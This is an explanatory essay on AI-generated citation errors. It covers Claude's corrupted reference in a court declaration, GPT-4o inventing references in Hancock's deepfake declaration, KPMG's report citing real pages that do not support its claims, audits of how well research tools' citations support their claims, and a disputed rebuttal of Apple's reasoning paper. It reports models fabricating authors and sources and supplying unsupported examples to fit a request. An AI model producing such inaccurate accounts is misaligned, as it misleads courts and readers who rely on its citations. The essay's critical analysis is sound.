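The publishers' lawyers raised the problem at a hearing on 13 May 2025. Two days later Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, the firm defending Anthropic, explained it in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). A colleague had found McGrath and Burke's article through a Google search, as extra support for Chen's statement. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

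Formatting with Claude also introduced smaller errors into two other citations. The web page title "Computing Necessary Sample Size" became "Sample Size Estimation", and the firm name "Windward Environmental" became "Lower Windward Environmental". The extra word probably came from the title of the firm's report on the Lower Duwamish Waterway.

In *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers asked how Claude could have ignored the details of the linked article. Claude may not have opened the page. The link contains a code for the journal and the year 2024, but not the title or authors, so Claude could have worked out the journal and year from the link and made up the rest. This is a guess, but it fits what Claude got right and wrong.

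The lawyers checked the citation by hand. According to Dukanovic, they clicked on the link, reviewed the article and confirmed that it supported Chen's statement. They also corrected the volume and page numbers, but did not notice that the title and authors on the linked page differed from those in the footnote.

A working link makes it easy to do the harder part of the check and miss the easier part. The link takes the checker straight to the right article, so they don't need to search for the title, and that search would have exposed the error at once. Correcting the page numbers also made the false reference look more trustworthy. To catch this kind of error, someone has to compare every part of the reference with the source's title page.

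A corrupted reference can also make a real source look invented. In the *Iovino Declaration*, a lawyer in another lawsuit explained why a court had said that two cases apparently did not exist. Both were real, but Claude 3 Opus had given them the wrong numbers for Westlaw, a legal database. Citation software had warned that it could not find them. The lawyer searched for them by name, found both, and left the wrong numbers in place. As with Chen's footnote, someone confirmed that the source existed without checking that the reference described it correctly.

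### What the magistrate judge did

In the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 23 May 2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the reference a "plain and simple AI hallucination". She thought the matter less serious than it had first appeared, because the article existed, the link worked and a person had found it.

Van Keulen was more troubled by the manual check, and wrote that it was unclear how a person could have missed a completely different title. The lawyers had also not followed a standing order from Eumi Lee, the district judge in the case. The order requires certification that lead trial counsel has personally verified the content. Van Keulen struck paragraph 9 and let the rest of the declaration stand, but wrote that the error undermined the whole declaration's credibility.

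Van Keulen then set the margin of error at about 11.3%. Anthropic had wanted 25% and the publishers 5%. At the hearing, both sides' experts had agreed that anything from 10% to 25% would be statistically valid. With an expected share of 0.006%, her choice required 5 million records, five times what Chen had proposed.

Van Keulen said the declaration's weakened credibility was a factor in her conclusion. But she also relied on the experts' testimony and weighed the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case, so nobody can tell how many of the extra 4 million records were due to the false citation.

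### How placeholders became references

Minnesota restricts the use of deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings) to influence elections. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged the law as a violation of free speech. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, defended it with declarations from two academics. One was Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford who studies technology and misinformation. His 12-page declaration had 15 citations, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024).

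The plaintiffs' lawyers could not find an article that Hancock attributed to Hwang, Zhang and Wang. The journal was real, but the cited pages belonged to other articles, the identifier led to an error page, and searches for the title found nothing. The law professor Eugene Volokh described this in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law*. He then checked the other references and could not find a second article, attributed to De keersmaecker and Roets.

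Hancock admitted that both references were false. GovTech reported that he also acknowledged a third error, in which the model had made up four authors for a real study.

In a second declaration, which Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes at length, Hancock explained how he thought the fabricated references had got in:

1. He listed his points in Microsoft Word and typed the word "cite" in square brackets wherever he still had to add a reference.
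2. He pasted some of these points into GPT-4o and asked it to draft a short paragraph.
3. GPT-4o wrote the paragraph and replaced the placeholder with an invented reference.
4. He pasted the paragraph back into Word and edited its substance.

Hancock was relying on the placeholders to remind him which citations were missing. Once GPT-4o replaced them, the gaps looked filled. He said he already knew suitable articles for both passages, including one he had co-written, and had intended to add them later.

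This account is plausible, but Hancock reconstructed his prompts from memory and could not recall their exact wording. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024), the plaintiffs' lawyers objected that he had no need to rely on memory because ChatGPT keeps a history of past conversations. They also asked how someone who had edited the declaration extensively could overlook unfamiliar articles in his own field. The missing placeholders explain why he did not look for gaps, but not why he failed to notice two strange references when he read the text.

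### Why the judge excluded Hancock's declaration

Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the whole declaration on 10 January 2025, in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*. She accepted that Hancock was a qualified expert who had not meant to deceive, and she did not fault him for using AI in research. She also found his explanation "helpful, thorough, and plausible".

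The judge's main objection was that Hancock had signed a statement under penalty of perjury without checking its references. Courts have to be able to trust such statements, and false citations waste the time of the court and the other side. Lawyers who cite invented sources face serious consequences, and she thought experts should too. She was particularly troubled that he usually checks citations with reference software when he writes academic articles but had not done so for the court. She wrote that the false citations "shatter" his credibility even if his claims are accurate.

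Ellison had asked to file a corrected version of Hancock's declaration. The plaintiffs noted in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024) that if the court refused, Ellison would not object to the original being excluded. The remaining question was therefore whether Hancock could correct his mistake and still testify. Provinzino decided that he could not, at least for the plaintiffs' request to block the law while the case went on.

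The practical damage to the state was limited. Provinzino admitted the other expert declaration, by Jevin West of the University of Washington, which also gave background on deepfakes. The same day, she refused to block the law, for reasons unrelated to Hancock, and an appeals court upheld that decision in February 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

### Whether the experts' claims were wrong

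Chen's arithmetic was right, and anyone can reproduce her sample sizes by putting her values into the formula, without relying on her citations. But her statement that statisticians widely accept a 25% margin does depend on sources. McGrath and Burke suggest a relative margin between 10% and 50% for rare events. Dukanovic called this entirely consistent with Chen's figure, while Concord Music Group and the other publishers replied that a range does not make 25% a settled standard.

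The publishers have the stronger argument. The article supports 25% as a reasonable choice, but a recommendation from two statisticians doesn't show that the profession widely accepts it. The other two sources in the footnote were a protocol for a tobacco cessation trial and the waterway report. They could show that particular projects used a 25% margin, but hardly that it is a general standard. So even with the right title and authors, the citation would have supported only part of what Chen wrote.

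Hancock's claims have a similar weakness. In paragraph 19, he stated that deepfake videos are "more likely to be believed than text-based misinformation". He replaced the invented source with a 2021 editorial by him and Bailenson. He described it as arguing that misleading audiovisual information *may* be more likely to be trusted than verbal messages.

The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute quoted a passage from the editorial that says people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. This is weaker evidence against Hancock than it looks, because the passage seems to be about noticing that a speaker is lying rather than that a video is fake. Its examples include court transcripts and interrogation videos. Still, in the passages the two sides quote, the editorial presents Hancock's claim only as a possibility, while he had stated it as fact. His claim may be true, but the replacement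 source does not establish it.

The wording of the claims may also have changed during drafting. In Hancock's reconstruction, he wrote in his notes for paragraph 19 that deepfake videos are more likely to be believed. The comparison with text, which the plaintiffs attacked, appears only in the finished paragraph.

His notes for paragraph 21 said that people have trouble telling real from fake even after a deepfake is revealed. The declaration says that they may struggle even when they know that deepfakes exist. A study of people who were told that a particular video was fake would not necessarily support a claim about people who were only warned that fakes exist.

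Hancock wrote down the prompts from memory and edited the paragraphs afterwards, so we cannot tell whether he or GPT-4o made these changes. In either case, replacing the reference would not be enough. When a model has drafted both the sentence and the citation, someone also has to compare the sentence with the real source.

### How much to distrust the rest

Provinzino's ruling does not show that Hancock was wrong about deepfakes. A court may exclude a statement to protect the value of an oath without deciding whether the statement is true, much as a conference may reject a paper over false references without judging its results. A reader who only wants to know whether the claims are true has to judge what the false citation implies about the rest of the document. That depends mostly on what else the model was used for and what can be checked without trusting the author.

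According to Dukanovic, Claude only formatted citations in Chen's declaration. That is a good reason to check every citation it formatted, but not to doubt the calculations. The lawyers' investigation found two more errors. However, Dukanovic is a lawyer, and Concord Music Group and the other publishers pointed out that Chen herself had not explained how she prepared the declaration or whether she had used Claude. If Claude also helped with the analysis, more of the declaration would need checking.

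Anthropic called this "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority", which is largely fair. A reader could follow the link to the article, and Dukanovic argued that her firm would have corrected the reference if the publishers' lawyers had raised it when they first noticed it. But Anthropic understated how badly the manual check failed. If Anthropic's lawyers missed a completely different title, they could have missed other things too.

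Hancock used GPT-4o much more widely. *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT 'hallucinations' in court statement* (The Stanford Daily, 2024) quotes his statement that he uses such tools for "search, analysis, formatting and drafting". An error could therefore have entered at several points, including his summaries of other people's research, and a reader of the declaration can't tell which sentences GPT-4o originally drafted.

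Hancock said that he stood by every substantive point in the declaration and that recent research supported each one. His expertise makes this more credible than it would be from a lawyer with no background in the subject. But despite that expertise, he had signed a declaration that cited two invented articles about deepfakes. Until someone had checked the remaining references and the sentences that relied on them, it was reasonable to trust the declaration much less than his reputation would suggest.

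The law firm Willkie compares the two cases in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) and concludes that greater errors bring greater penalties. The outcomes fit that rule, but a judge might also be more lenient with a witness whose lawyers introduced the error, as Chen's did, than with one who made the mistake himself, as Hancock did.

A later case in Washington State suggests that an expert can't count on such leniency. According to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026), a lawyer admitted helping prepare expert reports whose false citations came from two AI tools. The experts apparently had not checked the citations. In its most recent order, the court excluded one expert's report because the invented citations made its opinions inherently unreliable.

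## KPMG's report on AI agents, and real sources that do not support the claim

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how organisations around the world serve their customers. "Agentic AI" is the industry's term for AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out a task in several steps and can take actions such as searching or booking. Part of the report describes organisations in many countries that supposedly use AI agents, and people may well cite such a report as evidence of how widely businesses have adopted language models.

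In June 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, examined the 45 endnotes in KPMG's report. Many have wrong details, but the more serious problem is that they often lead to real web pages that do not support what KPMG wrote. In the two court cases, the main problem was references that misdescribed an article or described one that did not exist.

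### What GPTZero found in the endnotes

A typical endnote gives an organisation, a title, a website or publisher and a year, but no link. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, the company's software and an in-house expert judged five of the references accurate. Another 28 seemed to point to a real source but had reworded titles or false details. The remaining 12 were too vague to match to any source with confidence.

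The 28 are corrupted references. GPTZero calls 16 of them hallucinations, but it uses that word even when a real source exists, and it did not establish that any of the 45 references was fabricated outright. It was also fairly generous in rating five references "accurate", since its own notes list a wrong year or author for three of them.

The expert then compared the 33 sources that GPTZero could identify with the claims they were meant to support. Combining GPTZero's two tables gives these counts:

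| Reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 14 | 12 |

The numbers are small, but they show no sign that accurate references are more likely to support the claims they are cited for. One of the five accurate references is to a magazine article about the Swiss bank UBS and Microsoft. GPTZero found that the article did not describe AI agents.

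In 11 of the 14 unsupported cases, GPTZero objected that the source doesn't describe AI agents or is too old to do so. For example, KPMG cited a Microsoft customer story for a claim about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, but the "agents" in that story are people. Searching the cited pages for the word "agent" would have raised doubts about most of these claims within minutes, but the KPN story contains the word, so a checker would also have had to read the sentence it appears in.

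Some of the verdicts are debatable. GPTZero says one footnote seems to be two paragraphs too late, which could be an ordinary editing mistake. It rated a source about Mercedes-Benz as partial support, but its only comment is that a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, which concerns the source's reliability rather than whether it supports the claim. GPTZero reports no second opinion on any verdict, and it has a commercial interest in finding errors, since the article ends by inviting readers to try its citation checker. However, it published its likely match for each endnote, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

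If the verdicts are correct, 14 of the 33 assessed citations (42%) are unsupported. By comparison, roughly one in ten quotations in medical articles is seriously wrong. GPTZero found the report through an automated search for documents with suspicious citations, so the 42% figure doesn't show that consulting reports are usually this bad.

### References that nobody can check

The 12 vague endnotes are unverifiable attributions because each identifies an organisation and a topic, but not a document. One reads "Alza.cz. AI-enhanced Retail Logistics. 2025." Alza is a large Czech online shop, and the best match GPTZero could suggest was the shop itself. Another endnote names the Slovak bus company Slovak Lines and its "Travel and Transportation Services".

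Readers can't disprove a claim with such a vague reference, because if they find a page on Alza's website that says nothing about AI, KPMG might have meant a different page. GPTZero left these 12 claims unassessed for that reason, so the vaguest references in the report did not receive the harshest verdict. A checker should treat a claim like this as having no source until someone can name one.

A statistic elsewhere in the report has a similar problem. KPMG wrote that 55% of chief executives rank AI "as their top investment priority" and cited "KPMG research". GPTZero found this suspicious because KPMG's *CEO Outlook*, a survey published the same month, put the figure at 71%, and the previous year's survey put it at 64%. But the survey described AI as "a top investment priority". More executives will call AI one of their top priorities than will call it the top one, so both figures could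 be right. A reader can't tell, because "KPMG research" might mean this survey or another.

### A rail company and an energy company

One case study says that East Japan Railway Company (JR East) uses AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions. Its endnote cites "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications", MaaS Alliance, 2019. The MaaS Alliance promotes mobility as a service (MaaS), which combines trains, buses and other transport in a single service. The closest match GPTZero found is a 2019 press release headed "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance", which does not mention AI.

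The press release's date alone could have made a reader suspicious. Companies could not buy agentic AI in 2019, so a source from that year can't show that JR East uses it. GPTZero concludes that the claims are "probably fabricated", which goes a little further than the evidence, because JR East might have introduced such agents by 2025 and a 2019 press release can't confirm or rule that out.

The second case study is about Verbund, an Austrian electricity company. KPMG wrote that the company uses AI agents for real-time analysis as part of an "energy-as-a-service ecosystem". The endnote seems to refer to a 2025 press release about an investment by Verbund's venture capital unit in Qurrent, a Swedish startup developing an AI platform to optimise energy use across a grid.

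The case study therefore seems to credit an investor with a product made by a company it invested in. KPMG also described agents that manage smart appliances and the charging of electric cars, but the press release doesn't mention appliances, car charging, weather forecasts or AI agents. According to GPTZero, Qurrent's platform is for commercial and industrial customers rather than households.

A quick check could easily miss this error because the press release is real and recent, concerns AI and energy, and has Verbund's name in the headline. To notice the error, someone has to check which company is doing what.

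### What the organisations and KPMG said

A claim may still be true even if the source cited for it doesn't support it. The organisations concerned are the most likely to know, and the Financial Times contacted four of them. It reported their replies in *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*.

- **UBS:** KPMG had written that the bank uses AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance. A spokesperson called this "factually incorrect", and the bank said it would ask KPMG to remove the claims.
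- **Swiss Federal Railways:** A spokesperson said it was "not accurate" that the railway offers agents that help passengers plan and book journeys.
- **Transport for London:** A spokesperson called the claim that it uses agents to manage congestion and coordinate transport "misleading".
- **NHS Greater Manchester:** KPMG had written that it uses agents to predict readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals. A spokesperson said that this "doesn't really align" with the press release it seemed to be based on, which was about an AI tool for lung cancer.

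The first two replies are plain denials. The other two are weaker, and could be true even if the claims only exaggerated something real. GPTZero had marked the citations for all four claims as unsupported, so its verdicts held up where somebody tested them. The published evidence doesn't show whether the other ten unsupported claims are true or false.

KPMG International took the report off its websites while investigating how it came to be published. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the firm takes accuracy seriously and expects staff to follow its AI guidelines, which include having people validate content and verify sources. By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated some of the report's claims.

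### How a search for examples could produce such claims

KPMG did not say in its statement whether anyone used AI to write the report. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) accordingly lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* was less careful, stating that the firm had used AI to help write the report. OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* also presents AI as the cause of the false citations, in a summary labelled as AI-generated.

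GPTZero's evidence is indirect. The endnotes repeatedly reword titles and put an article's subject where its author should be, and GPTZero thinks a person would not do this so consistently. Its AI detector also rated the case studies GPTZero shows as likely AI-generated, but this is weak support because the detector is the company's own. A person writing short endnotes from a template might also put the organisation first and describe the page in their own words. Endnotes 32 to 40 are stronger evidence because they follow a different format and include four of the five accurate references. At the least, this suggests that KPMG did not prepare all the endnotes in the same way.

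GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI research tool for companies using agentic AI in various markets, and that the tool supplied them too readily. That is an inference, but it would explain how the report came to cite real sources for claims they do not support. Somebody who asks for two Austrian companies that use AI agents is assuming that two exist. The tool searches for Austrian companies and AI, and finds pages about chatbots, forecasting software and investments. If none of them involves an agent, it should return no examples. But a model asked for examples may supply them anyway, by describing an ordinary AI project as an agent. The cited page is then real, but the word "agent" comes from the request.

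This account fits the 11 citations whose sources do not describe AI agents. But KPMG advises companies on adopting AI, and an employee looking for examples to suit a report on agentic AI might have stretched the sources in the same way without using a language model. The invented details in the Verbund case study are harder to explain this way, though an employee could have taken them from another page and cited the wrong one.

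If a research tool did write the Verbund case study, it might have confused the two companies while passing information between its parts. Such tools often consist of several agents. Some search and summarise, others turn the summaries into notes, and one called the orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They ran three open-source research tools on 20 tasks and sampled sentences from each stage. They tested whether each sentence followed from what the agent that wrote it had received, and whether it kept the right citations.

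In the tools MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of sentences respectively. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the typical mistake at the early stages was a statement that the input did not support, while the orchestrator more often lost or misplaced citations. A summary that combines several pages about Verbund, Qurrent and home energy could easily attribute one company's product to another.

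These rates are approximate because a model, GPT-5 mini, judged the sentences. Its verdicts matched people's on 76% of the 50 sentences that people also judged. Hirsch and colleagues tried to fix the problem by telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and by giving it excerpts from the sources instead of notes. With these changes, the share of claims that their citations supported rose by only 5%.

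### How often research tools cite pages that do not support them

AI search has had this problem from the start. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) mentions a 2023 audit in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences written by commercial AI search engines. Later audits have tested much better models, but their results vary so widely that each audit's definition of support matters a great deal.

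The lowest figures come from *Cited but Not Verified*, a study by staff at PwC, one of KPMG's main rivals. They gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions, and a program paired each sentence of the models' reports with the page it cited. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the cited page supported the facts in the sentence only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, which did best. GPT-5.4 had working links in every report, but the pages it cited supported the facts only 48% of the time.

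The PwC team also varied how many times a model could use its tools. The table shows the share of citations whose page supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

*Cited but Not Verified* attributes the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix them up. This is plausible and fits what Hirsch and colleagues found about summarising several documents at once. But a model that has searched more may also write more specific sentences, which are harder to support. The test does not separate the two explanations, and both models are now several releases old.

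The scoring was strict, failing a citation if the page contradicted the sentence, lacked the fact or left the judge uncertain. The judge was again a language model, and the team calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often intend this, but if the link was meant for only some of those sentences, the method can mark the others as unsupported.

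*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports much higher figures from another evaluation. The creators of a set of 100 research tasks found that the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* seems to have drawn some of its questions from the same set, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The evaluations also used different models and different rules for matching sentences to pages.

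In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), three models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, answered unsolved biomedical questions with access to ten research databases. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations did not lead to a source. A model then compared the title and abstract of each real source with the claim. It judged that 37.4% of the sources supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it at all. The failure rate is therefore 15.9%, or 62.6% if partial support counts as a failure.

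The share of citations with no support also depends on the judge. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, put it at 10.6%. In a small check, people without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did and agreed with them only weakly to moderately, so Jeong treats 15.9% as provisional until experts have reviewed the citations. GLM-5.1 was both the first judge and one of the three models tested, but it does not seem to have favoured its own citations, as both judges rated them the worst.

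In Jeong's leading example, a model wrote that a Covid vaccine remained about 91% effective and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to another paper. The Verbund case is almost the reverse, because the source was relevant and the claim was wrong. A checker who finds that a source does not support a claim therefore still has to work out whether to replace the reference or rewrite the claim.

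The best source for an audit judged by people is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

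These figures count answers rather than citations, and they group together unsupported claims, missing sources and vague sources. One answer from Gemini had several of these faults. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed a passage to Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. It credited another claim to a Wikipedia page that "references sources", but did not link to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a *Le Monde* article that only subscribers can read.

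The journalists had asked the assistants to use their own organisations' reporting where possible, so they were well placed to spot misrepresentation. They also had a stake in the result, since the broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work. The answers date from May and June 2025, so the ranking of the assistants is weak evidence about current products. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier round.

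The rates differ across these audits, but in all of them a working link to a relevant page is much more common than a page that fully supports the sentence citing it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes the same pattern in medicine, citing *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Valid links did not ensure that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model had retrieved those sources.

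### Academic search tools

Some tools avoid invented references almost entirely. Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, for example, search databases of research papers and use a language model to write an answer from what they find. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, collected 50 references from each of Consensus and Undermind and ran them through a service that compares references with official records. It matched 93 with high confidence, of which 14 had small errors such as a wrong year. Tay looked up the other seven by hand and found they were all real works with faulty records. Some had no identifier, and one was missing the first word of its title.

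This was a small, informal test, as Tay acknowledges, but two studies from 2024 that Tay cites had similar results for other academic tools. The explanation lies in how such tools work. Tay describes a typical design:

1. The tool retrieves records from a database and labels them R1, R2 and so on.
2. The model writes an answer and marks each claim with one of these labels.
3. An ordinary program checks that every label matches a retrieved record, and asks the model to try again if one doesn't.
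4. The program replaces the labels with full references copied from the records.

The model never writes a reference, so it has little opportunity to invent one. A tool like this would probably have given the right title and authors for the article in Olivia Chen's declaration, where Claude wrote the reference itself. The tool can still repeat mistakes in the database, and it could cite invented papers if any got in.

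The program cannot tell whether the model has understood the paper. Tay distinguishes two failures. A model may take a point from R2 but label it R1, which further checks can catch, or it may choose the right label but overstate what the paper found, which is much harder to detect. Tay's test did not measure how often either happens, so its results are not evidence that the tools' answers are faithful to their sources.

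These tools would also have been of limited use in checking KPMG's case studies, or most claims about which companies use AI. The evidence for such claims is mainly in press releases and news articles, which databases of research papers generally leave out. Someone who used a general search tool to check the claim that JR East uses AI agents could have found the right press release, with a working link, and still repeated the claim.

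## A rebuttal of an AI paper written with an AI model

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published a paper arguing that leading reasoning models fail when puzzles get hard enough. A reply dated 10 June attributed the failures to flaws in the experiments. Its first version listed "C. Opus", Anthropic's model Claude Opus, as first author, and many people shared it as a refutation. Readers can check the reply with little more than the rules of two puzzles and some arithmetic. Some of its objections are sound, but they explain much less of Apple's result than the reply claims.

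### What Apple tested

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "thinking" switched on, to closely related models that answer directly. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They used puzzles rather than maths exams because they could enlarge a puzzle one piece at a time, and because models may have seen the exam questions in training.

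In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moving the largest disk, and then moving the smaller disks back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

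In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with up to three pairs, and three people for larger ones. The other two puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap places along a line, and Blocks World, in which the solver restacks blocks in a new order.

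Each model tried each puzzle 25 times. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are short pieces of text. A program then played through the moves, and the attempt failed if any move was illegal.

On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, scores fell to zero at about eight disks. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning.

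### Whether the models ran out of room

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that the models knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but had no room to write the solution down. In the reply's first version, this argument assumed that a model repeats its whole list of moves so far after every new move. Apple's instructions did tell models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution. At 10 tokens per move, a solution with M moves would then take

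10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens,

or roughly 5 × 4ⁿ for n disks. The table compares this with the tokens needed to write the list once.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, list written once | Tokens, list repeated after every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 4,960 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
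| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 336 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 5.4 billion |

With repeated lists, a model limited to 64,000 tokens could manage 6 disks, and one limited to 100,000 could manage 7. The first version gave these maximums as 7–8 and 8 disks, which match the sizes at which accuracy fell. It also stated that it allowed 5 tokens per move, but its formula used 10. The revised version acknowledges this error.

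Apple's results contradict the formula. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts with a limit of 64,000 tokens, but according to the formula, each of those solutions would have needed about five times the limit.

Readers pointed out that on large puzzles the models write the list only once, in the final answer. The revised reply therefore counts it once, which raises the limits to 12 disks for 64,000 tokens and 13 for 100,000. (The reply prints "12–13" for the smaller limit, but 13 disks need 81,910 tokens.) So the objection holds for 13 or more disks, which Claude and DeepSeek could not have solved in the required format, and Apple's revised paper leaves those sizes out. But accuracy had already collapsed at eight or nine disks, where the list takes up less than a tenth of the limit.

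Lawsen acknowledges this gap and now suggests that the models stopped early although they could have continued. The evidence is an output posted on Twitter, in which a model broke off a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some of Apple's failures. But a model that stops early leaves an incomplete list of correct moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. The first wrong move typically came at around move 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. The reply says that its overall conclusion "remains unchanged", even though the calculation that originally supported it has gone.

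*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) later tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. No single answer came near the limit, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress. The experiment covered only one model, with ten trials at each size, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models failed only because of the output limit.

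### Puzzles with no solution

The reply's best objection is that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles are impossible. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the rule, citing two mathematical papers. A boat that holds four or more people can take any number of pairs across, but a boat for two can take at most three pairs, and a boat for three at most five. Apple kept the boat at three while going beyond five pairs, and marked the models wrong for not solving the impossible puzzles. This was a serious mistake, and the revised paper stops at five pairs.

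It does not explain why the models did badly, though, because they also failed on puzzles that have a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get three pairs across the river in a two-person boat, which takes 11 moves, and it typically made its first mistake by move 4. Lawsen also claims that models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but does not quote any model that recognised one.

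It is odd that a model fails an 11-move River Crossing puzzle but almost always solves the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this is because the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. Lawsen argues that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, so solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. Both explanations could be true, and Apple's revised paper agrees that length does not predict which of two different puzzles will be harder for a model.

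When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues limited River Crossing to solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back without any actor leaving their own agent. Repeating this pattern takes all 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where no such simple pattern works.

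Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that Apple's poor River Crossing results were due to the unsolvable cases. But Gemini also did well with a two-person boat, and Apple's models had failed a solvable puzzle with that boat size, so part of the improvement probably comes from using a different model.

A smaller objection is that Apple's Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, although the grading program accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instructions may have wasted effort. Apple's revised prompt no longer mentions a minimum. Nobody seems to have tested how much the wording mattered.

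### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but gives no accuracy figures and acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a reliable estimate. The result is still plausible, because the standard program is only a few lines long and is a common textbook exercise.

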